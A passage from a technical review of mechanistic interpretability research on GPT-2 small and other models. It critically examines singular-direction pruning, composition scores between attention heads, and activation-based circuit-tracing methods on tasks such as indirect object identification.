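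That concern is reasonable, but it means the two kinds of mask identify different directions. An OV mask picks out directions whose values differ between the clean and corrupted prompts in a way that matters, while a QK mask picks out directions the head needs, including any whose values are the same on both prompts. Pruned QK directions are also set to zero, which Wang and colleagues found to be a noisy way to ablate heads.

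### Results on three tasks

Ahmad and colleagues used IOI and two other tasks. In the greater-than task, the model must complete "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a number above 14. In the gender pronoun task, it completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she".

| Task | Directions pruned | KL divergence | Accuracy, pruned / full | Exact match |
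|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.32% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.21% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 96.81% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

Exact match is presumably the share of prompts on which the pruned and full models have the same most likely token. A KL divergence of 0.21 means that, for tokens sampled from the full model's predictions, the pruned model assigns a probability that is, on geometric average, about 81% of the full model's. Ahmad and colleagues report that choosing directions at random or by the size of their singular values gave much higher divergences.

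The circuits are larger than the pruning percentages suggest. For IOI, pruning 91.32% of 37,000 directions leaves about 3,200, which is still too many for a person to read through and say what the circuit does. The 26 heads in the circuit of Wang and colleagues have 3,354 QK and OV directions in total, so the mask keeps almost as many directions as those heads contain. The mask does remove more, though, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP running, and the MLPs account for another 18,400 directions.

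In the gender task, the size of a direction's singular value is a poor guide to its importance. One OV direction in layer 11 has a singular value of 22.07 and promotes words such as "her" and "herself", yet its mask is almost 0. Its average activation is nearly the same on prompts that call for "he" (0.755) and prompts that call for "she" (0.774). It promotes feminine words on both, so replacing its activation with one from a corrupted prompt changes very little.

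Ahmad and colleagues also intervened on directions whose activations do depend on gender. They replaced each activation with its average on prompts of the opposite gender, and in some runs multiplied the resulting change:

| Multiplier | "he" predictions that became "she" | "she" predictions that became "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The swap flips the predictions with what the paper calls "perfect accuracy" only when it is amplified. At normal strength, it lowered the average logit difference on "she" prompts from 2.84 to 1.01, so the directions carry much of the signal on those prompts but rarely enough to change the predicted pronoun. The researchers also added the change directly to the final residual stream, which tests the directions' direct effect on the logits but not any effect through later heads.

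### The greater-than score

The exact match of 0.33 may exaggerate the effect of pruning, because the task has many right answers. Suppose the full model gives 28 a probability of 0.050 and 30 a probability of 0.049, and the pruned model reverses the two. The exact match for that prompt is 0, although the predictions have barely changed and both answers are correct. The KL divergence supports this explanation, since it is almost the same as on IOI, where the exact match is more than twice as high.

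The KL divergence doesn't distinguish between probability that moved from 28 to 30 and probability that moved from 28 to 09, so it isn't enough to tell whether the pruned model still compares numbers or has only kept a rough preference for plausible years. A more informative score would be the total probability of the years after 14 minus the total for the years before it.

This kind of pruning may damage number-handling circuits more than others. A number stored on a circle needs two coordinates, and the L1 penalty applies to each separately. If one coordinate matters slightly less on the training prompts, the mask can shrink it and distort the circle. That could preserve the number's approximate size but lose its exact value, which would matter little for greater-than but would break modular addition. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test for this.

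Their analysis of individual heads also concerns where the model looks, and reveals little about how it compares years. In head 9.1 (layer 9, head 1), two QK directions each give their highest score to the last two digits of the start year on at least 99.8% of prompts. Three others do this on 73% to 82% of prompts, and all five have a mask of 1. A sixth direction does this on 90.9% of prompts but has a mask of about 0.00003. Training can drop it with little effect on performance because the other directions do overlapping work, so a low mask doesn't show that a direction is unrelated to the task.

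### Three directions in a name mover

The most detailed evidence for several functions in one head comes from head 9.6, a name mover in the IOI circuit. Ahmad and colleagues describe three of its 64 QK directions, numbered by the size of their singular values:

| Direction | Tokens it scores highly | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | The first token of the prompt | 0.53 |
| $S_7$ | Names, as opposed to actions | 0.64 |
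| $S_{28}$ | Names, especially at their first mention | 0.97 |

$S_1$ gives the first token a much higher score than any other token, whatever the task, and several other heads in GPT-2 small have a similar direction. $S_1$ would probably have had a lower mask if the researchers had filled QK directions with corrupted values, because the first token gets its high score on the corrupted prompt too.

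$S_7$ gives names an average score of 3.52 and actions such as "went" and "gave" an average of −4.44. GPT-2 small divides scores by 8 before the softmax, so a gap of this size multiplies a name's attention relative to an action's by about $e^{7.96/8} \approx 2.7$. The effect is clear, but one direction alone doesn't determine where the head attends.

$S_{28}$ has the highest mask and the least tidy pattern. Its score for "Kevin" is 5.22 at the first mention and 2.07 at the second, while its score for "the" is only 0.50. But its scores for "and" are between 2.92 and 3.85, higher than for the second "Kevin", so Ahmad and colleagues' name for this function, "entity salience", fits only roughly.

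These descriptions make it plausible that the head combines several kinds of information, but they don't explain what makes it useful in the IOI circuit. In "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", the head has to favor Jerry over Mary. $S_7$ gives the two names nearly equal scores, 2.87 for Jerry and 2.78 for Mary. $S_{28}$ lowers the scores of second mentions, but this doesn't affect Mary's first mention. According to Wang and colleagues, the preference comes from the S-inhibition heads, whose signal enters the name mover's query.

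The labels in the table describe only the tokens that score highly as keys. The S-inhibition signal would appear in the query's half of the score, $u_k \cdot x_i$, at the final token. One of the three directions could well read it. One could test this by patching the output of the S-inhibition heads along each $u_k$ in turn and checking whether the head attends to a different name.

Two other name-copying heads come closer to the missing step. In head 9.9, second mentions score an average of 2.31 points lower than first mentions along one direction, which resembles S-inhibition. In head 10.0, a direction favours the correct name in about 54% to 59% of cases, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance if the alternative is the other name.

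Labels based on the highest-scoring tokens can also reflect superficial features of the prompts. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) applies SVD to head activations and flags dominant directions that shift when the surface of the prompt changes, a check that would help here. Ahmad and colleagues report that $S_1$ and $S_7$ behave consistently across tasks, which is some protection against this problem.

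### Are singular directions the right units?

All of this assumes that a head's functions align with its singular directions. But SVD ranks directions by how much the matrix amplifies them, regardless of what the model uses them for.

The assumption fails most clearly when two singular values are equal. Take a matrix that passes a plane through unchanged, with $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2 = 1$, $u_1 = v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $u_2 = v_2 = (0, 1)$. Suppose the model stores something useful along $f = (0.71, 0.71)$, halfway between the two read directions. Given $f$, the matrix should output $f$. If we keep only the first direction, it outputs

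$$(0.71,\ 0) = \tfrac{1}{2} f + \tfrac{1}{2} g, \qquad g = (0.71, -0.71)$$

Half of the wanted output remains, along with an equal amount of $g$, which is orthogonal to it. Keeping both directions restores $f$ but also keeps anything else the model stores along $g$. So if the head had one function along $f$ and another along $g$, no mask on these directions could separate them.

The matrix has another SVD whose directions are $f$ and $g$ themselves. When singular values are equal, the choice of axes is arbitrary, and the axes the software returns depend on details unrelated to the model. Exact ties are unlikely in a trained network, but near-ties cause almost the same problem. With singular values of 1.01 and 1, the axes are no longer arbitrary, but keeping one of them still retains only about half of the wanted output. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their masks can only select among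 fixed axes and suggest letting the directions move a little during training.

MLPs raise a different problem, because the effects of separate directions add up in an OV matrix but not after an MLP's non-linearity. The directions that $W_{in}$ writes are mixtures of neurons, and the non-linearity acts on each neuron separately. If one direction adds 1 to a ReLU neuron's input and another subtracts 1, the neuron outputs 0, but the two directions alone would give outputs of 1 and 0, which sum to 1. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) nonetheless reports that singular directions of MLP weights in the GPT-2 family are interpretable as pairs of a detector and an effect.

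*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) partly explains why the singular directions of attention heads are often interpretable. It uses a toy model in which the features (the vectors that represent concepts) and the singular vectors are both observable. Each token is a sum of features, and the model learns to reconstruct the features and to attend from one token to another when a chosen pair of features is present.

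When a single pair mattered, the head devoted one singular direction to it. Franco and colleagues also prove what that direction should be. If $x_1$ is the feature to detect in the query and $y_1$ the feature to detect in the key, the trained QK matrix has rank one, with

$$u_1 \propto (XX^\top)^{-1} x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto (YY^\top)^{-1} y_1$$

where the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are all the features that can occur in the query and in the key. The singular vectors equal the features only if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise they tilt away from features that could be confused with the one of interest. For example, if the query features are $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the formula gives $u_1 = (0.8, -0.6)$. This is at right angles to $x_2$, so the head never mistakes $x_2$ for $x_1$, but its cosine similarity with $x_1$ is only 0.8. The direction that a head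 reads along can thus differ from the direction in which an earlier head stored the information.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real models. Franco and colleagues also prove that alignment persists under small departures from an even spread, but their theorem requires a deviation below 0.5, and they estimate deviations of 10 to 55 in GPT-2 small. However, this limit is stricter than necessary in the toy model. When they fixed its features at similarly uneven arrangements, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75 even at deviations near 55.

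They also trained heads on many pairs at once. With 20 pairs, every feature lined up with its own singular vector. These results don't cover the tie in the example above, because they gave each pair a different target score, which encourages distinct singular values, and their theorem that features become orthogonal assumes the first singular value is strictly larger than the second. When there were more pairs than the head had dimensions, the pairs with the lowest target scores shared the weakest singular direction, and the head could no longer distinguish them.

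Nobody knows the true features in real models, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, a few singular directions should account for how far that token's score exceeds the average of the others. One to four directions were typically enough in the IOI heads of Pythia-160M, and a few were also enough in most heads of GPT-2 small. The pattern vanished when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so a few large singular values can't explain it. The biggest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values.

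This is good evidence that singular directions are better than arbitrary axes, but the count of one to four is probably too low. It is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, and terms can be negative. If four directions contribute 5, 4, −3 and −2, the total is 4, and the first direction reaches it alone, so the count is one even though all four affect the score.

A method could also find directions without using the SVD of the weights. *Beyond Patching* (2026) applies SVD to a task's gradients, collected across paraphrases, so its directions depend on the task from the start. Subcomponents can also be learned by training, in which case they don't have to be orthogonal.

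Directions can also be built into the model. *Directional Routing in Transformers* (Taylor, 2026) does this in a model with 433 million parameters. Each head learns four directions, and a small network called a router sets how much of the head's output along each direction to remove for each input. Switching the router off, so that nothing was removed, reduced induction accuracy from 93.4% to 0.0% and the probability of the right answer to almost zero on all eight factual recall prompts. The model clearly depends on the removal, but not necessarily on the router adjusting it to each input. On the prompt "The capital of France is", removing half of the output along every direction regardless of the input left the logit of "Paris" at 4.10, compared with 4.73 normally and −6.21 with the router off. It is also unclear which heads carry out induction, because removing the three that Taylor identified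 as induction heads lowered accuracy only to 92.5%, while removing control heads lowered it to 86.6%. The results come from a single training run, and Taylor tested only the induction and recall circuits.

### A set of directions without connections

Ahmad and colleagues analyse each matrix separately. They list this limitation first, and it is the one that matters most for compositional circuits. Training adjusts all the masks together, so a direction in an early head can be kept because a later head depends on its output. But the result is a set of about 3,200 directions for IOI, with no record of which ones feed into which.

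Suppose the mask keeps ten OV directions in an S-inhibition head and ten QK directions in a name mover. The masks don't show which of the 100 possible links between them carry the signal, or whether any do, since both heads could matter for other reasons. Finding out requires comparing what one head writes with what the other reads, as *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) does, and then intervening on the link itself.

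## Directions that connect one head to another

A communication channel is a low-dimensional subspace that one component writes to and a later one reads from. Comparing two heads' weights can only show that a channel is available. Measuring how much passes through it on a given prompt requires recording activations, and testing whether the behaviour depends on it requires an intervention.

### Scoring the overlap between two heads

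Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score that measures the overlap between what one head writes and what a later head reads, using only their weights:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\|W_2 W_1\|_F}{\|W_2\|_F\,\|W_1\|_F}$$

Here $W_1$ is the earlier head's OV matrix. $W_2$ comes from the later head, and is its QK matrix for K-composition, the transpose of its QK matrix for Q-composition, and its OV matrix for V-composition. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

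The SVD makes the score easier to interpret. Let $u_k$ be the write directions of $W_1$, with singular values $\sigma_k$, and let $b_l$ be the read directions of $W_2$, with singular values $\tau_l$. Then

$$\text{CS}^2 = \frac{\sum_{k,l} \sigma_k^2\, \tau_l^2\, (b_l \cdot u_k)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2\, \sum_l \tau_l^2}$$

The squared score is a weighted average of the squared cosines between every write direction and every read direction, so it can be low even when one write direction matches a read direction perfectly.

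Take two heads the size of those in GPT-2 small, each with 64 equal singular values in a 768-dimensional stream. If their directions are random, the squared cosines average 1/768, so the score is about 0.036. Now let one write direction of the first head coincide with one read direction of the second. That pair has a squared cosine of 1. The other 63 directions on each side are at right angles to the shared one, and their $63 \times 63$ pairs average 1/767, which gives

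$$\text{CS} = \frac{1}{64}\sqrt{1 + \frac{63^2}{767}} \approx 0.039$$

The shared pair has a cosine of 1, compared with a typical value of 0.036, but the score for the whole matrices has risen by only 8%. If the channel uses a weak direction, the score barely changes. For example, if each matrix has one singular value equal to 10 and 63 singular values equal to 1, a perfect match between two of the weak directions leaves the score at 0.036.

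### Channels of one or two directions

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found this problem in GPT-2 small, where pairs of heads known to interact in the IOI circuit didn't reliably have higher composition scores than random pairs. They therefore split one head's matrix into its rank-one pieces and scored each piece separately against the other head. The piece's singular value cancels, so the score for write direction $u_k$ is $\|W_2 u_k\| / \|W_2\|_F$. In the example with equal singular values, the shared direction now scores 0.125 and the other 63 score about 0.036 each, so the channel is easy to spot.

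They tested one link of each kind from the IOI circuit:

- *Query.* Each S-inhibition head has one direction that scores far higher than its others against name mover 9.9. In head 8.6, this direction is five standard deviations above the average.
- *Value.* Duplicate-token head 3.0 has two directions that stand out against the S-inhibition heads.
- *Key.* No direction of previous-token head 4.11 stands out against induction head 5.5.

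The evidence so far comes from the weights, but Merullo and colleagues also intervened on the query and value channels. They measured how much more attention the name mover pays to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated name, on a scale where 1 means that all its attention goes to the correct name. Deleting the channel direction from a single S-inhibition head usually lowered this score by 7% to 14%, though it had little effect in head 7.3. Keeping only the channel direction in each S-inhibition head lowered the score from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the direction with the largest singular value in each head lowered it to 0.04. The channel directions therefore carry much of the signal, but other directions must carry some too.

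They also replaced a head's whole output with a multiple of its channel direction. For head 8.10, a negative multiple made the name mover avoid whichever name came first, and a positive multiple made it avoid the second. The replacement contained no information from the prompt, so the direction alone can control where the name mover attends. It selects a name by its position in the list rather than by its identity, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues found. Directions from unrelated heads didn't have this effect.

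Patching the S-inhibition channels between nearly identical prompts also had a large effect on the model's answer. It lowered the logit difference by 97.5%, which left the two names almost tied, and the model switched to the other name in 35% of cases. A direction that earlier researchers had optimised for this task lowered the difference by 111.5% and switched the answer in 45.1% of cases. Merullo and colleagues came close to those results with channels they read off the weights, without any optimisation.

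They then used the channel to study why the model fails on longer lists. In their Laundry List task, a prompt names several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. They tried many combinations of values along the channel directions of three S-inhibition heads and recorded which object the name mover attended to. The three-dimensional space divided into regions, one for each place in the list. With nine or ten objects, the regions became small and started to break up, which may be why the model does badly on long lists.

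Setting the channel to a suitable region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The gain shows how strongly the channel controls the answer, but the researchers had to supply the correct object's place in the list. The model would still need a way to find that place itself.

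A direction can score highly against the name mover without playing a role in a particular task. The best-scoring direction belongs to head 8.3, which isn't in the IOI circuit. Removing this direction changed the name mover's attention score on IOI by less than 0.01. In ordinary text, adding a multiple of it increased the name mover's attention to the token that head 8.3 attends to, from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect varied between examples. The two heads can communicate, as the weights suggested, but the weights don't show when they do so or how much it matters.

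### The missing key channel

The lack of an outlier for key composition is a serious gap because induction depends on key composition. A method that looks for one or two outstanding directions would therefore miss the connection between heads in induction, the best-understood compositional circuit.

The most likely explanation is that this channel is wide. An S-inhibition head only has to indicate the first name or the second, which takes one direction. A previous-token head has to record which of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens came before, precisely enough for the induction head to match it. If all 64 write directions in the earlier example lay in the subspace that the later head reads, each would score 0.125 and none would stand out. The whole-matrix score would also be 0.125, but that is more than three times its random value. So the whole-matrix score works best for wide channels, which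 may be why Elhage and colleagues could use it to detect K-composition in their two-layer model. Scoring each direction separately works best when the channel is narrow.

Other explanations are possible. Merullo and colleagues report the result for one pair of heads, and another pair could behave differently. The singular directions could also be the wrong axes for this link, with the signal spread over several of them even though the channel is narrow.

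Some support for a wide channel comes from Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They object that the composition score gives extra weight to directions with large singular values, so they discard the singular values and compare only the subspaces. If the columns of $U$ are orthogonal unit vectors that span what one head writes, and those of $U'$ span what a later head reads, the projection kernel is

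$$\text{PK} = \|U^\top U'\|_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The first of the angles $\theta_i$ is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions orthogonal to those already chosen from the same subspace. The kernel is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and 64 when they are identical. If they share exactly five directions and are otherwise orthogonal, the kernel is 5.

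In GPT-2 small, the kernel is high between previous-token heads, including 4.11, and induction heads. A wide channel would produce this overlap, but head 4.11 also scores highly with the keys of many other heads, so the overlap may not be specific to induction. The result is clearer in a two-layer model, where the top two previous-token heads both score highly with the strongest induction head and all other pairs score low.

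In the example with one shared direction, the kernel rises from 5.33 to 6.17. Yamagiwa and colleagues' approximation for random subspaces gives a standard deviation of only about 0.11, so the rise would be obvious if all other pairs of heads overlapped at random. A narrow channel is therefore hard to see only if the overlaps between trained heads vary much more than random ones. The noisy composition scores in GPT-2 small suggest that they do.

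To compare the two measures, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers and checked whether the top pairs contained heads with a labelled role. They started from the labels of Wang and colleagues and added more previous-token and induction heads, for a total of 36 labelled heads out of 144. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random ranking would score roughly 0.25:

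| The later head reads through its | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Keys | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Values | 0.289 | 0.215 |

The kernel does better in every row, and its average was also higher in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. But this test measures whether the right heads appear near the top, not whether the method connects them correctly, so a high score between a duplicate-token head and an unrelated induction head would count as a success. For values, the kernel is barely better than chance, and its 20 highest scores don't include the link from duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads, where Merullo and colleagues found a two-dimensional channel.

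The projection kernel has a practical advantage in the many newer models that use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its position. The rotation comes between $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so the two no longer combine into one fixed QK matrix. Merullo and colleagues list this as a limitation of their query and key scores. The kernel uses $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately, and rotating a key afterwards doesn't change the subspace it came from. But the kernel is computed only from weights, so it can't show whether a head uses the overlap on a particular prompt.

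### Tracing a signal on one prompt

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, choose the directions separately for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, a head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is the sum of 64 terms $\sigma_k (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$, one for each pair of singular directions. They treat the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise, and the remaining terms as the signal. If the terms are 9, 6, 1, 0.5, −1 and −2, the last four add up to −1.5, and including the 6 would make the sum positive, so the signal consists of the 9 and the 6. This rule leaves every negative term out of the signal, even one that lowers the score a lot.

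Franco and Crovella looked at cases where a head places more than half its attention on one token other than the first. The signal usually had at most 20 terms, and often only two or three. S-inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad set, as expected if comparing token identities takes many directions. This makes a wide key channel for induction more plausible. Scores on unrelated text were similarly sparse.

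The next step is to find out which earlier heads wrote the signal. If $S$ is the set of directions in the signal and an earlier head wrote $o_i$ at the query position and $o_j$ at the key position, its contributions are

$$c_i = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; u_k \cdot o_i, \qquad c_j = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; v_k \cdot o_j$$

The square roots split each direction's strength equally between the two positions. Flipping the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so one has to fix their signs before adding, for instance by making the token's own projections positive. For each position, the method keeps the smallest group of earlier heads that supplies 70% of the total contribution, then repeats the procedure from each of them.

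When the trace uses all 64 directions, many earlier heads seem to contribute to the name movers' queries, and the known S-inhibition heads don't stand out. When it uses only the signal directions, head 8.6 stands out for name mover 10.0, and heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 stand out for name mover 9.9.

Franco and Crovella traced 256 IOI prompts back from the three name movers. When they kept only the most frequent edges, 52% of the heads they found were in the circuit of Wang and colleagues (precision), and they found 69% of that circuit's heads (recall). The extra heads aren't necessarily mistakes. For example, Wang and colleagues hadn't traced the name movers' keys, and very early heads appear to contribute to those keys in the new trace.

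The trace is observational and takes one run of the model per prompt, with no corrupted prompts. Causal checks support many of its edges. Franco and Crovella subtracted the part of an earlier head's output that lay in the signal directions, or added it a second time. Subtracting it lowered performance for almost all the edges they tested, and adding it raised performance. For comparison, they also made edits along the same number of the later head's other directions. The edits typically changed the length of the residual vector by less than 1%, so the drop in performance is unlikely to come from a large general disturbance.

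The method decomposes only attention scores, so it can trace Q- and K-composition but not V-composition. It could explain why an S-inhibition head attends to the second "John", but not how the information that "John" is a repeat entered the value that the head copies. It also leaves out MLPs.

Knowing which directions carry a signal doesn't explain what they represent. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, try to label them automatically. They use "channel" for the route from one token to another through a single head, not for a link between heads. In their account, singular directions act as gates. Information moves between two tokens when the receiving token projects strongly onto a query direction and the source token projects strongly onto the matching key direction. If $\omega_j$ and $v_j$ are the singular values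 and read directions of the OV matrix, the source token $h$ then writes a vector of length

$$\sqrt{\sum_j \omega_j^2\,(v_j \cdot h)^2}$$

scaled by the attention weight.

A language model labels each direction by describing the text that activates it most. In one head of Llama 3.2-1B, the label for the second query direction was about festivals, and the label for the matching key direction was about months, holidays and seasonal events. These labels fit the head's attention from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween". Setting that pair's singular value to 0 weakened the attention, which is causal evidence about where the head attends but not about the model's answers.

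The rest of the evidence is weight-based and observational, and the labels should be treated with caution. Cho and colleagues point out that automatic labelling can produce plausible descriptions of random directions, and many of their singular directions received a score of 0. Their formula for the attention score also leaves out the rotary embeddings that Llama models use, so it is exact only when a token attends to itself. For multi-step circuits, researchers would still have to match a labelled read direction in a later head to a write direction in an earlier one.

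### Ranking links by query, key and value

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) use one procedure to cover all three kinds of composition. They run the model once and hold its attention weights and neuron activations fixed, which turns the model into a linear graph. They then take each component's direct contribution to the answer's logit and pass this credit backwards through the graph.

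The method first splits a head's credit among the positions the head attended to, according to how much each contributed to the head's output. It then splits each position's share equally among query, key and value. Within each branch, the method credits earlier components in proportion to what they wrote. For example, if a component wrote $c_j$ at the key position, its share of the key branch is proportional to $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, c_j$. A floor in the calculation prevents shares from becoming enormous when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

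Chen and colleagues applied this to 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small and ranked the earlier heads that feed each known head. The table gives the median rank of the best-placed head in each class, first without the heads in layer 0 and then with them:

| Link | Branch | Rank without layer 0 | Found without layer 0 | Rank with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition to name mover | Query | 1 | 100% | 3 |
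| S-inhibition to name mover | Key | 10 | 48% | 21 |
| Duplicate-token to S-inhibition | Value | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| Induction to S-inhibition | Value | 2 | 96% | 5 |
| Previous-token to induction | Key | 3 | 98% | 7 |

The method recovers every link that Wang and colleagues established, and it agrees with them that S-inhibition heads feed into the name movers' queries, not their keys. It also finds the link from previous-token heads to the induction heads' keys, for which Merullo and colleagues found no direction that stood out. Using each class's highest-ranked head favors classes with more heads, but this doesn't explain the induction result because there are only two previous-token heads.

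Excluding layer 0 matters more, because its heads receive a lot of credit on any prompt, including control prompts in which no name repeats. Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads act like a constant bias. But head 4.11 supplied 2.92% of the credit entering the induction heads on IOI prompts and only 0.46% on the controls. This is good evidence that the link is related to the task, but the comparison requires a suitable control prompt, and the method was meant to avoid needing one. Chen and colleagues had no such control for the greater-than task.

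The ranks are observational. In a separate test on Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the method's scores for how strongly a component influences later ones predicted the damage from cutting off that component's output. The rank correlations within a layer were between 0.72 and 0.96. But each cut removed a component's output from the inputs of all later attention layers or all later MLPs, so the test supports the scores for a component's total influence, not for any single link.

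The graph also uses whole heads as its units, so it can show that a previous-token head feeds an induction head's keys, but not how many directions the link uses. A causal test could measure this by matching the subspace that head 4.11 writes with the one that head 5.5 reads through its keys, then patching the link along the best-matched direction, the best two, and so on. If patching one or two directions changed where the induction head attends as much as patching the whole link did, the link would be narrow. If the effect kept growing over dozens of directions, a search for single outstanding directions could never have found the link.

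## Directions taken from activations

Researchers can also look for directions in a model's activations rather than its weights. The simplest way is to subtract the activations on one input from those on another. A more elaborate way is to propose a variable and train a subspace until swapping its contents between two inputs changes the output as swapping the variable's value should.

### Scoring heads with answer tokens

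In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) obtain a direction by running each possible answer through the model by itself. For a question about the capital of France, they run "Paris" and "Rome" separately and take the difference between the two last-layer vectors, $\Delta r$. They hypothesize that an answer token passes through the same components that would produce it, in which case this difference should help identify the circuit behind the answer.

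They also need a clean prompt ("The capital of France is") and a corrupted one ("The capital of Italy is"). If $\Delta y_c$ is the change in what component $c$ writes to the residual stream between these prompts, its score is

$$S_c = \Delta y_c \cdot \frac{\Delta r}{\|\Delta r\|}$$

Saurez and colleagues make the comparison in the component's own space, before its output matrix, to avoid what they describe as noise, although the dot product is the same in either space.

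Suppose the answer direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. A head whose output changes by $(3, 4)$ scores 5, and one whose output changes by $(4, -3)$ scores 0. But the second head could still matter if the first head's query depends on it, so the method also scores edges. Let $\Delta k$ be the change in a later head's key, and $\Delta x$ the change in the residual stream that the head reads. An earlier component $i$ then receives this share of the key channel:

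$$R_i^{(K)} = \frac{\Delta y_i \cdot W_K^\top \Delta k}{\Delta x \cdot W_K^\top \Delta k}$$

The shares of all earlier components add up to 1, though some can be negative. For example, contributions of 6, 3 and −1 give shares of 0.75, 0.375 and −0.125. The query and value channels have matching formulas.

To weigh the three channels against each other, Saurez and colleagues use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. They run the head with all eight combinations of clean and corrupted query, key and value, and score each output along the answer direction. If $S_{QK}$ is the score with a clean query and key but a corrupted value, and so on, the query's credit is

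$$\phi_Q = \tfrac13(S_Q - S_\emptyset) + \tfrac16(S_{QK} - S_K) + \tfrac16(S_{QV} - S_V) + \tfrac13(S_{QKV} - S_{KV})$$

For example, if a head scores 6 whenever its query and key are both clean and 0 otherwise, the query and key get 3 each and the value gets 0. Restoring one channel at a time would give none of them credit. The method works backwards from the last layer, multiplying each later head's importance by these weights and shares and adding the result to the earlier component's score.

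The table compares the resulting circuits with those of two gradient-based methods, EAP and EAP-IG, on IOI and on making verbs agree with their subjects. The score is the area between the circuit's faithfulness at different sizes and perfect faithfulness, so lower is better:

| Model | IOI: Fingerprints | IOI: EAP | IOI: EAP-IG | Agreement: Fingerprints | Agreement: EAP | Agreement: EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
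| GPT-2 small | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

EAP-IG does better than the new method everywhere, but on IOI the new method roughly matches plain EAP in the three larger models without using gradients. The published scores contain at least one error, since they pair a distance of 0.00 with an area under the faithfulness curve of 1.50, when perfect faithfulness would give 1. The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, the difference between the two answers' unembedding vectors. That direction already determines the logit difference, so it is unclear how much running the answers through the model adds.

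A more serious problem for multi-step circuits is that Saurez and colleagues look only at the final token position and ignore indirect effects from earlier ones. The method can therefore follow Q-composition back from the answer, but it misses K- and V-composition at earlier positions. In an induction circuit, for example, it would miss the link from the previous-token head to the induction head's key.

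In the IOI circuit, nine of the 26 heads act before the final position. The method can trace the name movers' queries back to the S-inhibition heads, but it can't trace those heads back to the ones that detect the repeated name. Its Shapley values also attribute the S-inhibition heads' effect mainly to their keys, whereas Wang and colleagues found that these heads receive the signal about the repeated name through their values.

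### Passing on a "+1" function

Activations can also represent a task. When a prompt contains examples, such as countries paired with their capitals, a few attention heads write vectors that carry information about the task from the examples to the new question. Adding one of these "function vectors" to the model's activations can make the model perform the task on a prompt without examples.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) traces how a model passes on one such function. Its prompts contain sums that are all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by 3+3, so the answer that fits the examples is 7. All six models tested picked up the pattern to some extent, even when the correct answer didn't appear in any example.

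They compared these prompts with ordinary addition in Gemma-2 9B, a Google model, and used path patching to find three groups of heads:

1. At each example's answer, previous-token heads attend back to the "=" before it. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model has already drafted the ordinary sum there, so these heads can record how the printed answer differs from it.
2. At the final "=", function induction heads attend to the answers in the examples and bring back the "+1".
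3. Heads in the last two layers combine this with other information to produce the prediction.

The circuit resembles an induction circuit, except that the previous-token heads' output feeds into the later heads' values instead of their keys, so it is part of the information the later heads move.

The evidence is strongest for the second group. With 16 examples per prompt, the model got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the same heads' outputs on the ordinary-addition prompt. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. Since the model could still add, the six heads pass on the extra step and not the addition.

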